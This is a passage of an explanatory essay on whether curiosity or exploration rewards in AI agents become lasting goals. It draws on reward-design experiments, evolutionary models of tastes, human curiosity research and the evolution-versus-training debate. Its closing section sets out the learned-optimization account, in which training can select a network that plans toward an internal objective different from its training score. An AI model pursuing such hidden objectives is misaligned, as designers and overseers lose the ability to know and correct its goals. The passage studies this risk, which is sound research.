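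This bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it has no memory of where it has just been. It models the world as if its present observation contained everything relevant. Once it has found a worm at the end of a corridor, its model always predicts that there may be a worm there, even just after it has looked and found nothing. Singh and colleagues say the model "hallucinates" food.

The search could mix two ingredients:

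$$r(s,a)=\beta_F\,\phi_F(s)+\beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right).$$

The first is a reward for eating, where $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second is a reward for neglected actions, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. The part in brackets is 0.5 after two steps, 0.9 after ten, and close to 1 after many. Unlike a count-based bonus, which only shrinks, this one starts to grow back as soon as the bird does something else.

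| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating worms, the bird typically ate about one and then got stuck. Random wandering did about 56 times better, and the best reward did more than six times better than random wandering. Under the best reward, the bird earned about 0.89 for an action it had not tried for ten steps, six times the 0.147 it earned for eating. Without the eating reward, though, the bird would have had no reason to eat a worm it was standing on.

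In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran the same forgetful bird, with its exploration reward, for 200,000 steps alongside one that remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal. The bird with a memory needs no bonus. It goes to one of the two possible places, and if the worm is not there, it goes to the other. On this grid, the best such route takes 8⅔ steps per worm on average, or 0.1154 worms per step, and Sorg and colleagues measured 0.1153. The forgetful bird averaged 0.0745 worms per step, or 65 per cent as many.

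Both birds search the corridors, the one with a memory because a worm may be there and the forgetful one because neglected actions are rewarding. The reward largely makes up for the missing memory, but having a memory is better.

### How the benefit changes with planning depth

Sorg and colleagues then varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, from zero to nine, while letting it see the worm from anywhere. At each planning depth, they searched again for the best weights on eating and on neglected actions.

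With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward, so the bonus made no difference. At a planning depth of eight steps or more, the bird could plan its way to the worm from any square, so it already behaved optimally with a reward only for eating. At the depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal. In some cases it improved the bird's performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

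Without the bonus, a bird that plans three steps ahead and is six steps from the worm picks a plan at random, because none of its plans ends in a meal and they all look equally good. The bonus keeps it moving on from squares it has just visited until the worm is within three steps.

But this bird has almost nothing to find out. It can see the worm, and it soon learns how its own movements work. The bonus sends it to squares it already knows, so the value of information is close to zero. Sorg and colleagues also averaged performance over 200,000 steps, nearly all of them after the bird had learned its world. Faster learning, which is the purpose of such rewards according to the sample-efficiency reply, therefore can't be the main source of the benefit. Here the bonus makes up for poor foresight, and the bird's need for it doesn't decline over its lifetime.

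The same experiment supports the opposite conclusion when the limit is removed. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an unbounded agent has no use for a reward that differs from the designer's, since it can already do as well as possible by pursuing the designer's reward. In his dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) says this follows directly from the definitions. If the designer can choose any rule for turning histories into actions, one of those rules is already the best by the designer's measure.

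Sorg and colleagues suggest that an exploration reward will generally help most at some level of ability between a random agent's and a perfect one's, though their direct evidence is one curve from one nine-square grid. If they are right, making a weak agent more capable could at first increase what it gains from the reward. For example, a bird that plans a few steps ahead gains a lot, while one that cannot plan at all gains nothing.

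### Who searches for the reward?

These results bear on the second step of the counter-reply, the claim that selection can favour making exploration a goal, because the researchers themselves tested different rewards and kept the one whose agents ate the most. Evolution may do something similar with animals. Ordinary AI training does not, because it adjusts the system's behaviour under a reward fixed by the designer. The experiments do not show the third step, that a network trained only on task reward would come to value exploration for its own sake.

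The researchers also chose which quantities the search could combine. In the foraging experiment there were two, and the search only had to set the balance between them. Singh and colleagues explain that they included neglected actions because they expected systematic exploration to help. The search confirmed that it did and found how much weight to give neglected actions. It could not have produced curiosity without a suitable quantity to work with, or discovered that a small memory would be better.

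Searching for a good reward also takes computing time. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Strong Mitigation* that the earlier work had ignored this. A designer with limited computing power might do better to use all of it for planning. To test this, they built an agent with two parts that share the same computing time. One part tries out different rewards and judges them by the task reward, and the other acts on the current reward.

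On a 15-square version of the foraging task, the two-part agent did better than the ordinary agent when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, even counting the time it spent searching for a good reward. With more time, the ordinary agent did better by planning further ahead using the task reward alone, and it was optimal at a depth of eleven steps. The two-part agent can also keep revising its reward during its life, so it could drop a bonus that had stopped helping.

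Bratman and colleagues also tried the board game Othello, which has about $10^{28}$ positions. With the same planning settings, the two-part agent could take nearly twice as long per move, but it played better when given equal time. This shows that the method works outside tiny grids, but it is weak evidence about curiosity because the rewards in Othello were for having pieces on particular squares.

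### Why would evolution give animals tastes?

Economists have asked a similar question about people. If evolution selects for descendants, why do people want food and sex for their own sake, instead of wanting only descendants and working out how to have them? In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue that wanting only descendants would be best for someone who fully understood how the world works, but that it helps everyone else to want some of the intermediate steps as well.

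In their model, an agent can accept or refuse an option, such as a meal that is risky to get. It succeeds, which might mean surviving to reproduce, with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it refuses. The agent does not know these probabilities. It receives a signal about each and turns both signals into estimates using the same rule. Call the estimated advantage of accepting $\delta$ and the true advantage $\Delta=p-q$. The agent gets a utility of 1 from success and an extra utility $y$ from the act of accepting, so it accepts when

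$$\delta+y>0.$$

The best decisions would come from accepting whenever the true advantage is positive. Evolution can't give the agent the true advantage, but it can adjust the taste $y$. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of $y$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid\delta=-y]=0.$$

The agent should be undecided exactly when accepting and refusing are actually equally good on average. If its own estimates already achieve this, the best $y$ is zero, and the agent doesn't need to value the act itself.

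One of their examples shows how a taste can help. Refusing the meal always gives a one-in-three chance of success, but the agent's impression of that chance is pure noise, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of success from accepting is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but the agent perceives it exactly. On average, the agent thinks refusing is safer than it is, so it refuses too often. The best correction is a taste for eating of $y=\tfrac13$, which raises the agent's success rate from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. An agent that knew the true odds would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time. As with the forgetful bird, the added reward recovers part of what the agent loses through its limitation.

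Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it is much harder for evolution to improve the agent's beliefs than to change its tastes. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots slightly more, and selection will favour the change if carrots are good for it, however complicated the reasons. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take vastly more trial and error. They also show that if the agent must use one rule for all its signals, even the best such rule will usually leave mistakes that a taste can correct.

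In the model, the right strength for a taste depends on how much the agent misjudges an action's value, not on the value itself. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people don't need a taste for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. They do not discuss curiosity, but applied to exploration, their result means that curiosity isn't worth having just because knowledge is very useful. The agent must also tend to undervalue exploring when the choice is close, as the certainty-equivalent caterpillar did. If it tended to overvalue exploring, the same formula would give it a distaste for exploring.

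A later model by Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, divides the knowledge differently. Evolution has encoded facts that stay constant over many generations, such as that fatty food is a good source of energy. The individual knows local facts, such as where the prey is today. If individuals also knew everything evolution had encoded, caring about offspring alone would be enough. Rayo and Robson show that, because they don't, evolution can produce the best choices by adding a separate term for the action itself to the utility of having offspring. A person with this utility would give up some expected offspring for more food, so the taste for food is a drive in the full sense. In their examples, how much the encoded information affects the choice depends on how precise it is compared with the individual's own.

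### Temporary and structural limits

Experience removes only some of an agent's limits. An agent that does not know the layout of a maze has a temporary limit, because it will learn the layout with enough attempts. An agent that has no memory or can plan only three steps ahead has a structural limit, which remains after 200,000 steps. A bonus that makes up for ignorance should therefore fade as the agent learns, but one that makes up for missing memory or foresight may have to last as long as the agent does.

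Sorg's dissertation includes a bonus designed for ignorance. His agent is certainty-equivalent and plans with the average of its beliefs about how its world works. Its bonus for an action is

$$\beta_R\,\sigma_R+\beta_T\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{s'}\sigma_{T(s')}^2},$$

where $\sigma_R$ measures how unsure the agent is about the reward for the action, $\sigma_{T(s')}$ measures how unsure it is about the chance that the action leads to state $s'$, and the two $\beta$s are weights. As the agent learns, these uncertainties shrink and so does the bonus. If the agent knows from the start that every action always has the same result, the bonus for an action disappears once the agent has tried it.

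He tested the bonus on a chain of five states in which one action gives a small immediate reward and the better one gives a larger reward later. The best policy scores an average of 3,677 points in 1,000 steps. For agents that began with separate, uninformed beliefs about every action in every state, the bonus raised the average score from 3,078 to 3,465. For agents that were given everything about the task except the probability that an action would misfire, it raised the score from 3,642 to 3,645, well within the margin of error. These figures closely fit the sample-efficiency reply, since the bonus helped much more when agents started with little information.

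Planning without allowing for future learning is also a structural limit, but it stops mattering once the agent has nothing left to learn. An agent with a structural limit therefore needs a lasting bonus only if the limit still causes mistakes after learning has finished. The forgetful bird's limit does, because each new worm appears somewhere the bird cannot see, and the bird cannot remember where it has looked. Sorg and colleagues conclude that for some limited agents "it is optimal to explore persistently and never converge". Such a bird can be competent, meaning that it has learned its task as well as its limits allow, and still need its exploration reward.

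A changing world can have the same effect. Sorg describes an agent that Richard Sutton built in 1990, whose model treated the world as fixed even though it changed. Sutton rewarded the agent for trying actions it had not taken recently, so it kept checking for changes.

Other structural limits call for avoiding places that the agent's model predicts badly, which is quite unlike curiosity. In another of Sorg, Singh and Lewis's experiments, the bird's grid includes a dark room that covers two squares, and the bird's sensor cannot tell them apart. With a reward only for eating, the bird keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. The researchers searched over combinations of three terms: a reward for eating, a reward or penalty for places where the bird's model makes persistent errors, and a bonus for rarely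 tried actions that fades with repetition. The best combination weighted eating at 0.267, model errors at −0.963 and rarely tried actions at 0.047. With it, the bird learned to take the long way round and ate more than six times as many worms.

This reward has one part for each type of limit. The small, fading bonus helps the bird learn its world. The large, lasting part is an aversion to what the bird can't predict, which is nearly the opposite of a curiosity reward for surprise. The same weights also worked well in another world, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm whenever it took the direct route. There the bird ate more than twice as many worms as with a reward only for eating. A lasting limit can thus favour a lasting goal that is useful in several environments, but that goal need not be exploration.

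Samuelson and Swinkels use a similar difference to explain the fear of snakes. They imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful. Someone who wrongly believes that the swamp is safe will find no evidence of the mistake until the fatal bite. A poisonous mushroom might kill two in a thousand people who eat it, which makes a meal more dangerous than a crossing, but it makes everyone else ill, so they learn to avoid it. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that because experience does not correct the mistake about the swamp, evolution would favour a fear of snakes that persists even when someone says that the swamp is free of them.

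This suggests that temporary limits should lead to temporary rewards, provided something can change the reward once the limit is gone. In Sorg's dissertation, an agent lives in a world with worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1, but the agent can catch a fish only by carrying a worm to it uneaten, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward for lives of different lengths, and each agent kept its reward for life. In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but had too little time left to benefit from it. The best reward for these lives strongly rewarded eating worms and heavily punished eating fish, even though the designer valued fish more.

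For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish. An agent given the best reward for a 25,000-step life keeps its dislike of fish even when it lives longer and is no longer short of time, so it goes on eating worms and falls behind.

Something similar may apply to evolved tastes that began as aids to learning. Samuelson and Swinkels cite Arthur Robson's argument that people could not learn which foods are good for them by counting their children, because they have too few children to learn from. A taste for certain nutrients gives them quicker feedback. This is an argument about sample efficiency, but the taste it explains lasts for life, because evolution cannot remove a taste from an individual who no longer needs it for learning.

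## Is human curiosity a sound precedent?

Human curiosity is the counter-reply's example of a taste that began as an aid to learning and then stayed. The evidence is strong that people want knowledge for its own sake. Whether this desire outlasts its usefulness is less clear, because some kinds of exploration fade early in life and others don't. The weakest part of the precedent is the comparison between how humans became curious and how a trained network might.

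### Wanting to know for its own sake

Around 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles made of pins, hooks and hasps. The monkeys got no reward for opening them, but they kept solving them and became skilled. When the researchers started putting food in the puzzles, the monkeys did worse.

This was awkward for the dominant theory of the time, which held that animals act to reduce a few bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and pain. Its defenders could reply that exploring was a secondary reinforcer, something that becomes rewarding because it has accompanied a reward. For example, a rat will press a lever to hear a click that has always come just before food. If the food stops, the click gradually loses its appeal and regains it only if the experimenter pairs it with food again. Exploring does not lose its appeal in this way. A monkey may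 tire of one puzzle, but a new one interests it even if none of the earlier ones contained food.

Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who specialised in curiosity, added in 1966 that young animals start to explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or safety. He therefore thought it increasingly unlikely that exploration derived from hunger, fear or any other bodily need. If he was right, exploration was rewarding from the start, rather than a means that the animal's own learning turned into an end.

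Researchers can measure how much people will risk for an answer. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment by Johnny King Lau and his colleagues. Hungry volunteers saw either a magic trick or a picture of tempting food, then a lottery wheel showing the odds of a gamble, which varied from trial to trial. Winning improved a volunteer's chance of learning how the trick worked, or of eating the food, at the end of the session, while losing made a mild but unpleasant electric shock more likely.

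People took the gamble to learn the secret of a trick as well as to get food, although the secret had no apparent use to them. Lau's team found the same willingness in two further behavioural experiments, and also ran two brain-imaging experiments. The magazine reports that curiosity and hunger appear to work through the same process in the brain.

A review by FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, *The seductive lure of curiosity*, reports that people will pay for information they can't use and ask for information that upsets them. One example is wanting to know how things would have gone if they had chosen differently. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, studied this with a version of a game in which players pump up a virtual balloon for money and lose the money if it bursts. People strongly want to learn what they could have won, even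 though the answer may make them feel regret.

The brain scans are weaker evidence than the gambles. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* (2020) found activity in reward-related regions when people chose to look at images of death, violence or harm. It also cautioned against concluding that the choice is "rewarding", because the same regions are involved in many other psychological processes. The same caution applies to the comparison between curiosity and hunger.

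A person who risks a shock for an answer they know is useless is pursuing information beyond the point where it serves any further goal, which makes their curiosity a drive in the sense that matters to the counter-reply. This holds even if, as a sceptic could say, the gamblers were only following a good general rule. Information is often useful in ways nobody can foresee, so someone who always tries to get it will do well on average, though they will occasionally take a shock for nothing. Curiosity may have evolved this way.

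In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) suggest how such a rule could work in the brain. People in their experiment were drawn to unfamiliar-looking options, even though how familiar an option looked had nothing to do with how well it paid. They concluded that the brain uses the novelty of an option's appearance to approximate how uncertain its value is.

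This is close to the count-based bonuses that engineers use to approximate the value of information. People in the experiment followed the approximation even though it failed. Human curiosity therefore seems to be both an exploration heuristic and a drive, and the counter-reply depends on its being both.

### Exploration in young animals and children

Some animals explore intensely when young and then nearly stop. *The ontogeny of exploratory object manipulation behaviour in wild orangutans* reports that the rate at which immature orangutans investigated objects rose steeply, peaked at about two years of age, and fell almost to zero by weaning, at seven to eight and a half years. While the young were still dependent on their mothers, the average length of a bout of exploring did not change with age, so the decline came from starting to explore less often.

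Songbirds have something more like a switch. An article in the magazine Asterisk describes how a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so the song stays as it is. Evolution can't step in during an animal's life to remove a learning reward that is no longer needed, but it can build in a timetable or a switch.

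The psychologist Alison Gopnik has done much to promote the corresponding idea about humans, that development is a process of "cooling off". The idea compares development to simulated annealing, a search method that tries many options at random early on, including bad ones, and becomes more selective as a setting called temperature falls. On this view, childhood is the hot phase, when people consider odd hypotheses that adults overlook and make worse choices as a result.

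Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, tested this on 281 people aged 5 to 55. Each round of their game used a grid of 64 tiles that hid different rewards, with neighbouring tiles paying similar amounts. Players had 25 choices and could either turn over a new tile or go back to one they had already seen. To describe a player's choices, Giron and colleagues gave every tile $x$ a value

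$$q(x)=m(x)+\beta\sqrt{v(x)},$$

where $m(x)$ is the reward the player should expect from the tile, $v(x)$ is the variance of that estimate, and $\beta$ is the player's exploration bonus. Suppose that one tile should pay 60 points with an uncertainty of 2, and another 50 points with an uncertainty of 20. A player with $\beta=0.5$ values them at 61 and 60 and prefers the safer tile. With $\beta=1$ the values are 62 and 70, so the player explores.

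The model had two other adjustable settings. One controlled how far a player generalised from a tile to its neighbours, and the other how random the choices were. All three changed quickly in childhood and then levelled off:

| Setting | Change in childhood | Estimated age at which it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus | Falls | 9.1 |
| Randomness of choice | Falls | 7.7 |
| Generalisation to nearby tiles | Rises | 12.7 |

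The youngest children, aged five to eight, explored too much. Their average reward per choice fell towards the end of a round because they kept turning over new tiles instead of going back to good ones. Older players looked at fewer tiles but found higher rewards.

These results partly support the view that exploration fades. Children begin with a large exploration bonus, which shrinks to a more suitable size. Giron and colleagues also ran standard optimisation algorithms to look for the best settings, and none did reliably better than adults aged 25 to 55. Adults had settled on a smaller bonus than the best algorithm, and Giron and colleagues suggest this is because directed exploration takes mental effort for people but not for the algorithms.

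But the bonus levelled off above zero. In every age group, the model with a bonus fit players' behaviour better than the one without it, although the comparison was less clear for the five- and six-year-olds. Exploring is useful in a game with 64 tiles and 25 choices, so we can't infer from this whether adults would keep exploring once it stopped being useful.

Why the bonus shrinks with age also matters. If getting better at the game were the cause, players should have explored less as they improved, but Giron and colleagues found no reliable improvement from round to round, or any age difference in it. The children already had a larger bonus when they started playing. The bonus may shrink on an inherited timetable, or because people learn from years of experience outside the laboratory. The study can't separate these explanations, and because it compared different people at different ages,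 it did not observe the bonus shrinking in any individual. A trained network would have a similar timetable only if its designer or its training supplied one.

### Curiosity in adults

If curiosity faded with competence, it should keep declining through adulthood as people learn more about their world. In *Curiosity across the adult lifespan*, Whatley, Murayama and colleagues (2025) found that whether it does depends on the kind of curiosity measured. Their final sample was 1,218 American adults aged 20 to 84. For trait curiosity, a person's general tendency to seek knowledge, participants rated how often statements such as "I enjoy exploring new ideas" applied to them. For state curiosity, which is momentary, they read 63 hard trivia questions and rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to know each answer.

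Older people scored lower on trait curiosity, meaning general curiosity, and higher on state curiosity, meaning curiosity about the trivia. The correlations with age were −0.18 and 0.16, and neither is large. If both relationships were linear, an 80-year-old would score about 0.7 standard deviations lower than a 20-year-old on trait curiosity and about 0.6 higher on state curiosity. Both patterns remained when Whatley and colleagues controlled for gender, race, education and income.

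One theory they discuss would explain the decline in trait curiosity by treating knowledge as a means. People who expect to live many more years have time to benefit from what they learn, while people who expect fewer prioritize close relationships and feeling well now. The caterpillar with five days to live stays on its weed for much the same reason. If this theory is right, part of human curiosity roughly follows the value of information.

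The rise in state curiosity is harder to fit into that account, because the answers to trivia questions are no more useful at 80 than at 20. Whatley and colleagues had predicted the rise, reasoning that older people know more and so can connect a new question to more of what they know. However, the older participants guessed slightly fewer of the answers correctly, which casts some doubt on this explanation. Whatever the reason, older people still wanted to know things they had no use for once someone asked them the question. But participants only rated their curiosity and didn't have to give up anything for an answer.

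In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured what adults do after they find what they were looking for. The 57 participants, whose average age was 24, moved through a network of pictures by clicking one of three disks below each picture. A chain of six pictures led to a goal, and wrong turns led to traps. At the fourth picture, one disk led out of the chain into a region of 50 other pictures. There, one disk always led back to the chain, and the other two led to another picture in the region at random.

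Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not that the chain led to the same goal practically every time. The chance of reaching the other two was roughly one in a hundred million. The researchers assigned the value of the reachable goal at random, so some people found the best prize in the first round and others the worst.

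The 21 people whose goal was worth 2 francs had good reason to look for a better one, and they searched the longest. Their searches showed no sign of getting shorter between the second round and the fifth. Some of the 17 people who already had the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random region, although there was nothing better to find. They had not simply got lost, since when participants drew a map afterwards, at least three quarters of them correctly drew each link on the way from the traps to the end of the chain, and 30 of the 57 got the whole route right.

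Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four models of the participants' choices. Three included an intrinsic reward, which was for novelty in one, information gain in another and surprise in the third. The fourth had no intrinsic reward but allowed for initial optimism about untried actions. The novelty model fitted best, both overall and within each group.

A person can work out after a few clicks that the region is random, and an agent that seeks information gain eventually loses interest in it. But after 25 visits to randomly chosen pictures, the chance that the next one is new is still about $0.98^{25}$, or 60 per cent. An agent that seeks novelty therefore has a reason to return even when it has nothing left to learn about how the region works. Artificial agents were attracted to Viteri and colleagues' mode of play that taught them nothing for a similar reason.

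People in the 2-franc group explored partly because they could sensibly hope to find more money, so the 4-franc group is better evidence of a drive. That evidence is still fairly weak, because only some of the group explored, they did so within a single session, and exploring took time but lost them no money. However, the researchers had excluded three other people from this group for taking more than three times the group's average number of clicks, which the researchers interpreted as inattention. If any of the three were exploring, the published figures understate how much people with the best prize explored. Modirshanechi and colleagues also say that their model, which has about 30 parameters, is better understood as a summary of people's choices than as a theory of how the mind produces them.

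Human curiosity therefore fades in some respects and persists in others. The bonus for uncertainty shrinks by about the age of nine, and general interest in new ideas declines slowly over adult life. But people are still drawn to new pictures and unanswered questions even when they have nothing to gain from them. An agent that resembled humans would explore more efficiently as it matured but would still waste some effort on novelty.

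### What corresponds to evolution?

Human curiosity can support a prediction about AI only if AI training resembles whatever made humans curious. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, thinks evolution does not resemble AI training. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is mainly about whether AI abilities will jump as suddenly as human abilities did, but its argument also covers values.

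Evolution works on two levels. Genes set up a brain with built-in rewards and a capacity to learn. The brain learns for a lifetime, and nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Natural selection slightly changes which genes are common only after that. If a brain updates itself twice a second over a 20-year generation, as Pope supposes, it takes about 1.2 billion learning steps for each step of evolution.

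Pope argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs", since each person learned from scratch in the environment they grew up in. Pope therefore objects to the way people often describe humans, as a single system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world, where its goals diverged from reproduction. The difference between ancestral and modern humans shows what happens when the same kind of learner starts again on different data. People usually want to know what a single trained AI network would do after moving from one environment to another, and the human case doesn't show that.

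This distinction particularly weakens the case for using curiosity as a precedent. Suppose a child opens a drawer, finds something new, gets a burst of reward from circuits present from birth, and becomes more likely to open drawers. The child is learning to pursue what triggers the reward. No means becomes an end during the child's own learning, because finding new things was an end from the beginning. Berlyne's observation that exploration appears early in life supports this reading.

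Also, no one switches off the reward for human curiosity. A designer can remove an agent's curiosity bonus when training ends, and the fourth step of the counter-reply is a claim about what the agent does after that. An adult's brain can keep rewarding novelty. Magic tricks and strange pictures may keep their appeal simply because that reward continues, so the persistence of human curiosity is poor evidence that a goal survives the loss of the reward that produced it.

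The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) proposes a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares evolution to the engineers who build an agent, the human genome to the training code they write, learning within a lifetime to the training itself, and an adult to the trained agent.

The more familiar comparison puts an automated search in that place instead. Usually this is gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve its score. Applied to curiosity, the two comparisons give different predictions:

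| In humans | If evolution corresponds to automated search | If evolution corresponds to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gradient descent or a similar search | People writing the code |
| Learning within a lifetime | Learning that the finished model does by itself as it runs | Training |
| An adult | The model after that further learning | The trained model |
| The innate reward for novelty | A drive that the search happened to find | A curiosity reward that someone wrote |

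In the engineers' version, an agent becomes curious because someone decided to reward curiosity. An agent that has only ever had a task reward would be like a child with no innate reward for novelty, and we can learn almost nothing about such a child from the human precedent. The precedent is more worrying in the search version, where the drive can arise without anyone intending it.

Byrnes thought the search version unlikely for human-level AI. It requires an automated search to design the learning algorithm from scratch, and the resulting algorithm to keep learning without further help from the search. He argued that automated search is good at producing complicated things that take little compute to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs, whereas learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles and take a great deal of compute to run, so people write them by hand.

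According to *Asterisk*'s article, Byrnes divides the human brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out knowing very little, and a mostly fixed steering subsystem, which supplies the rewards. The article lists play and exploration among the things these rewards encourage, because both build skills an animal will need later.

The steering subsystem cannot contain the concept of a prime number, so the theory has to explain how anyone could become curious about primes. Byrnes proposes that some circuits learn to predict the innate reactions from the brain's current thoughts. A thought about an abstract problem can then trigger a reward that originally responded to simpler things. According to the article, the theory is far from validated in its details. If something like it is true, an engineer who wrote a simple reward for novelty could end up with an agent whose interests went well beyond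 anything in the code.

### Replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought that Pope had gone too far. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he asks what we would conclude if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously and consistently. Surely that would have been some comfort to people who worry that AI won't share its makers' goals. If so, the fact that humans don't pursue fitness this way must be some evidence for that worry.

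He also questions whether Pope's account is reassuring. If values depend on what each learner experiences and not on the process that designed it, then AI values will depend on the details of training, which developers will keep changing as they build more capable systems.

In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, Pope used the same reasoning about evidence as the sample-efficiency reply. He considers the human outcome almost certain given how evolution works, whether or not the same thing happens in other kinds of training, so the human outcome can't support a general law.

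The relevant hypothesis is that networks turn useful means into lasting goals. Since humans have an innate reward for novelty, they would probably be curious for life whether or not the hypothesis is true. Human curiosity is no evidence either way for someone who thinks lasting curiosity is equally likely in both cases. Someone who thinks it is 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true should move, for example, from 50 per cent confidence in the hypothesis to 60. Mowshowitz's point is that the evidence should count for something, but it could still count for very little.

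Pope also rejects the version of the analogy that gives programmers the role of evolution. In the same comment, he writes that people he has persuaded often try to rescue the analogy this way, but that programmers' reasons for choosing a training method have little in common with evolution's reasons for "choosing" one. This is a good objection to predicting what engineers will do from what evolution did. It has less force against the narrower inference from human learning that a learner trained on a reward for novelty may come to like novelty, because that inference doesn't depend on where the reward came from.

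Another reply is that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests this in response to Yudkowsky and Soares, who use evolution to argue that training will not instil the goals its designers intend. A breeder has a purpose, watches the results, and can stop breeding from animals with an unwanted trait. If dogs that investigate everything made bad sheepdogs, a shepherd would notice and breed from the others. On this analogy, an unwanted curiosity drive would be most likely to survive if it helped during training or did no visible harm.

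### The cases closest to the human one

The human precedent is most useful when an engineer writes a curiosity reward by hand and keeps it on while the agent learns, because the agent is then in much the same position as the child with the drawer. A designer might choose such a reward because limited agents sometimes got more done with one in experiments by Singh and colleagues. The precedent suggests that an agent like this will pursue novelty for as long as the reward continues, even where there is nothing useful to find. It is little help in predicting what happens when the engineer reduces the reward to zero, because no human in these studies went through the equivalent.

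In the other close case, an outer training process produces an agent that then learns by itself, so the two levels of evolution do have a counterpart. The small network that learned to play two-armed gambling problems is a simple example. Byrnes acknowledged in an update that GPT-3, an early large language model, "sorta" learns this way as it processes text, though he didn't think it was the kind of learning that general intelligence would need.

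Language models that reason at length before they answer are closer to the human case. When training scores only the final answer, the model has to decide what to investigate during thousands of intermediate steps. There are still large differences, because developers can read those steps and reward or penalise them, while evolution had no access to anyone's thoughts. The model also begins each problem with everything it learned in training, whereas a baby inherits almost none of its parents' knowledge. This is why Gwern's argument that a copied network needs play less than a kitten does also applies to these models.

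How much this case resembles the human one probably depends on how long the agent must learn between corrections. The gambling network had only ten pulls per problem, so the outer process could reinforce useful exploration directly. Evolution could hardly reinforce individual discoveries, because an animal went through around a billion steps of learning between one correction and the next. It had to give the animal an internal reward that signaled, at the time, whether something was worth finding out. An AI system that learned for months on the job would be under similar pressure to have its own reward for discovery if its developers selected only on the results. If it did develop one, that reward would be part of the agent, and deleting a bonus from the training code would not remove it.

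## Do trained networks turn useful means into lasting goals?

The third step of the counter-reply is the claim that training can make exploration one of the network's own goals. There is a reasonable theory of how this could happen, and some trained agents have kept pursuing a means after it stopped being useful, but that means was not exploration.

### Where a heuristic can sit

An exploration heuristic can be part of the training algorithm, the reward function or the trained network. PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm used in many of these experiments, often includes an "entropy bonus", a small term that keeps the network's choices varied while it learns. This bonus is part of the training algorithm and stops when training stops. A count-based bonus is part of the reward function, and the designer can set its weight to zero. A heuristic is the agent's own only when it is in the network,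 as it would be if a network with fixed weights and no bonus headed for unvisited corridors in a maze it had never seen.

A network can learn an exploration heuristic from a reward and keep using it when the reward is gone. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text-based games about household chores, science experiments and crafting. In one run out of six, the model had no task and earned reward for the share it discovered of a checklist of places, objects and possible actions. They then tested the models on ordinary tasks, without this reward. One model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time, compared with 73.9 per cent after training on tasks alone. In failed runs, the rate of information-seeking was 7.5 per cent with the exploration training and 1.0 per cent without it.

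These models had learned to explore even when they were not rewarded for it. But exploring helped with the tasks, so it may have been only a strategy for completing them. A heuristic's presence in the network is necessary but not sufficient for it to be a drive.

### How a means could become a goal

The standard account comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider a network that makes plans towards an objective of its own, and describe its training as

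$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the behaviour they produce. $O_{\text{base}}$ is the score used in training, and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ is the objective the network plans towards. Training selects the weights whose behaviour scores best, without directly comparing the two objectives, so it can select a network with any internal objective that leads to high-scoring behaviour.

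In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on, so an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button behave identically. The delay gives a clue about which goal is being rewarded, because the reward arrives with the light, not the press. But both agents score equally well, so selecting on behaviour can't separate them.

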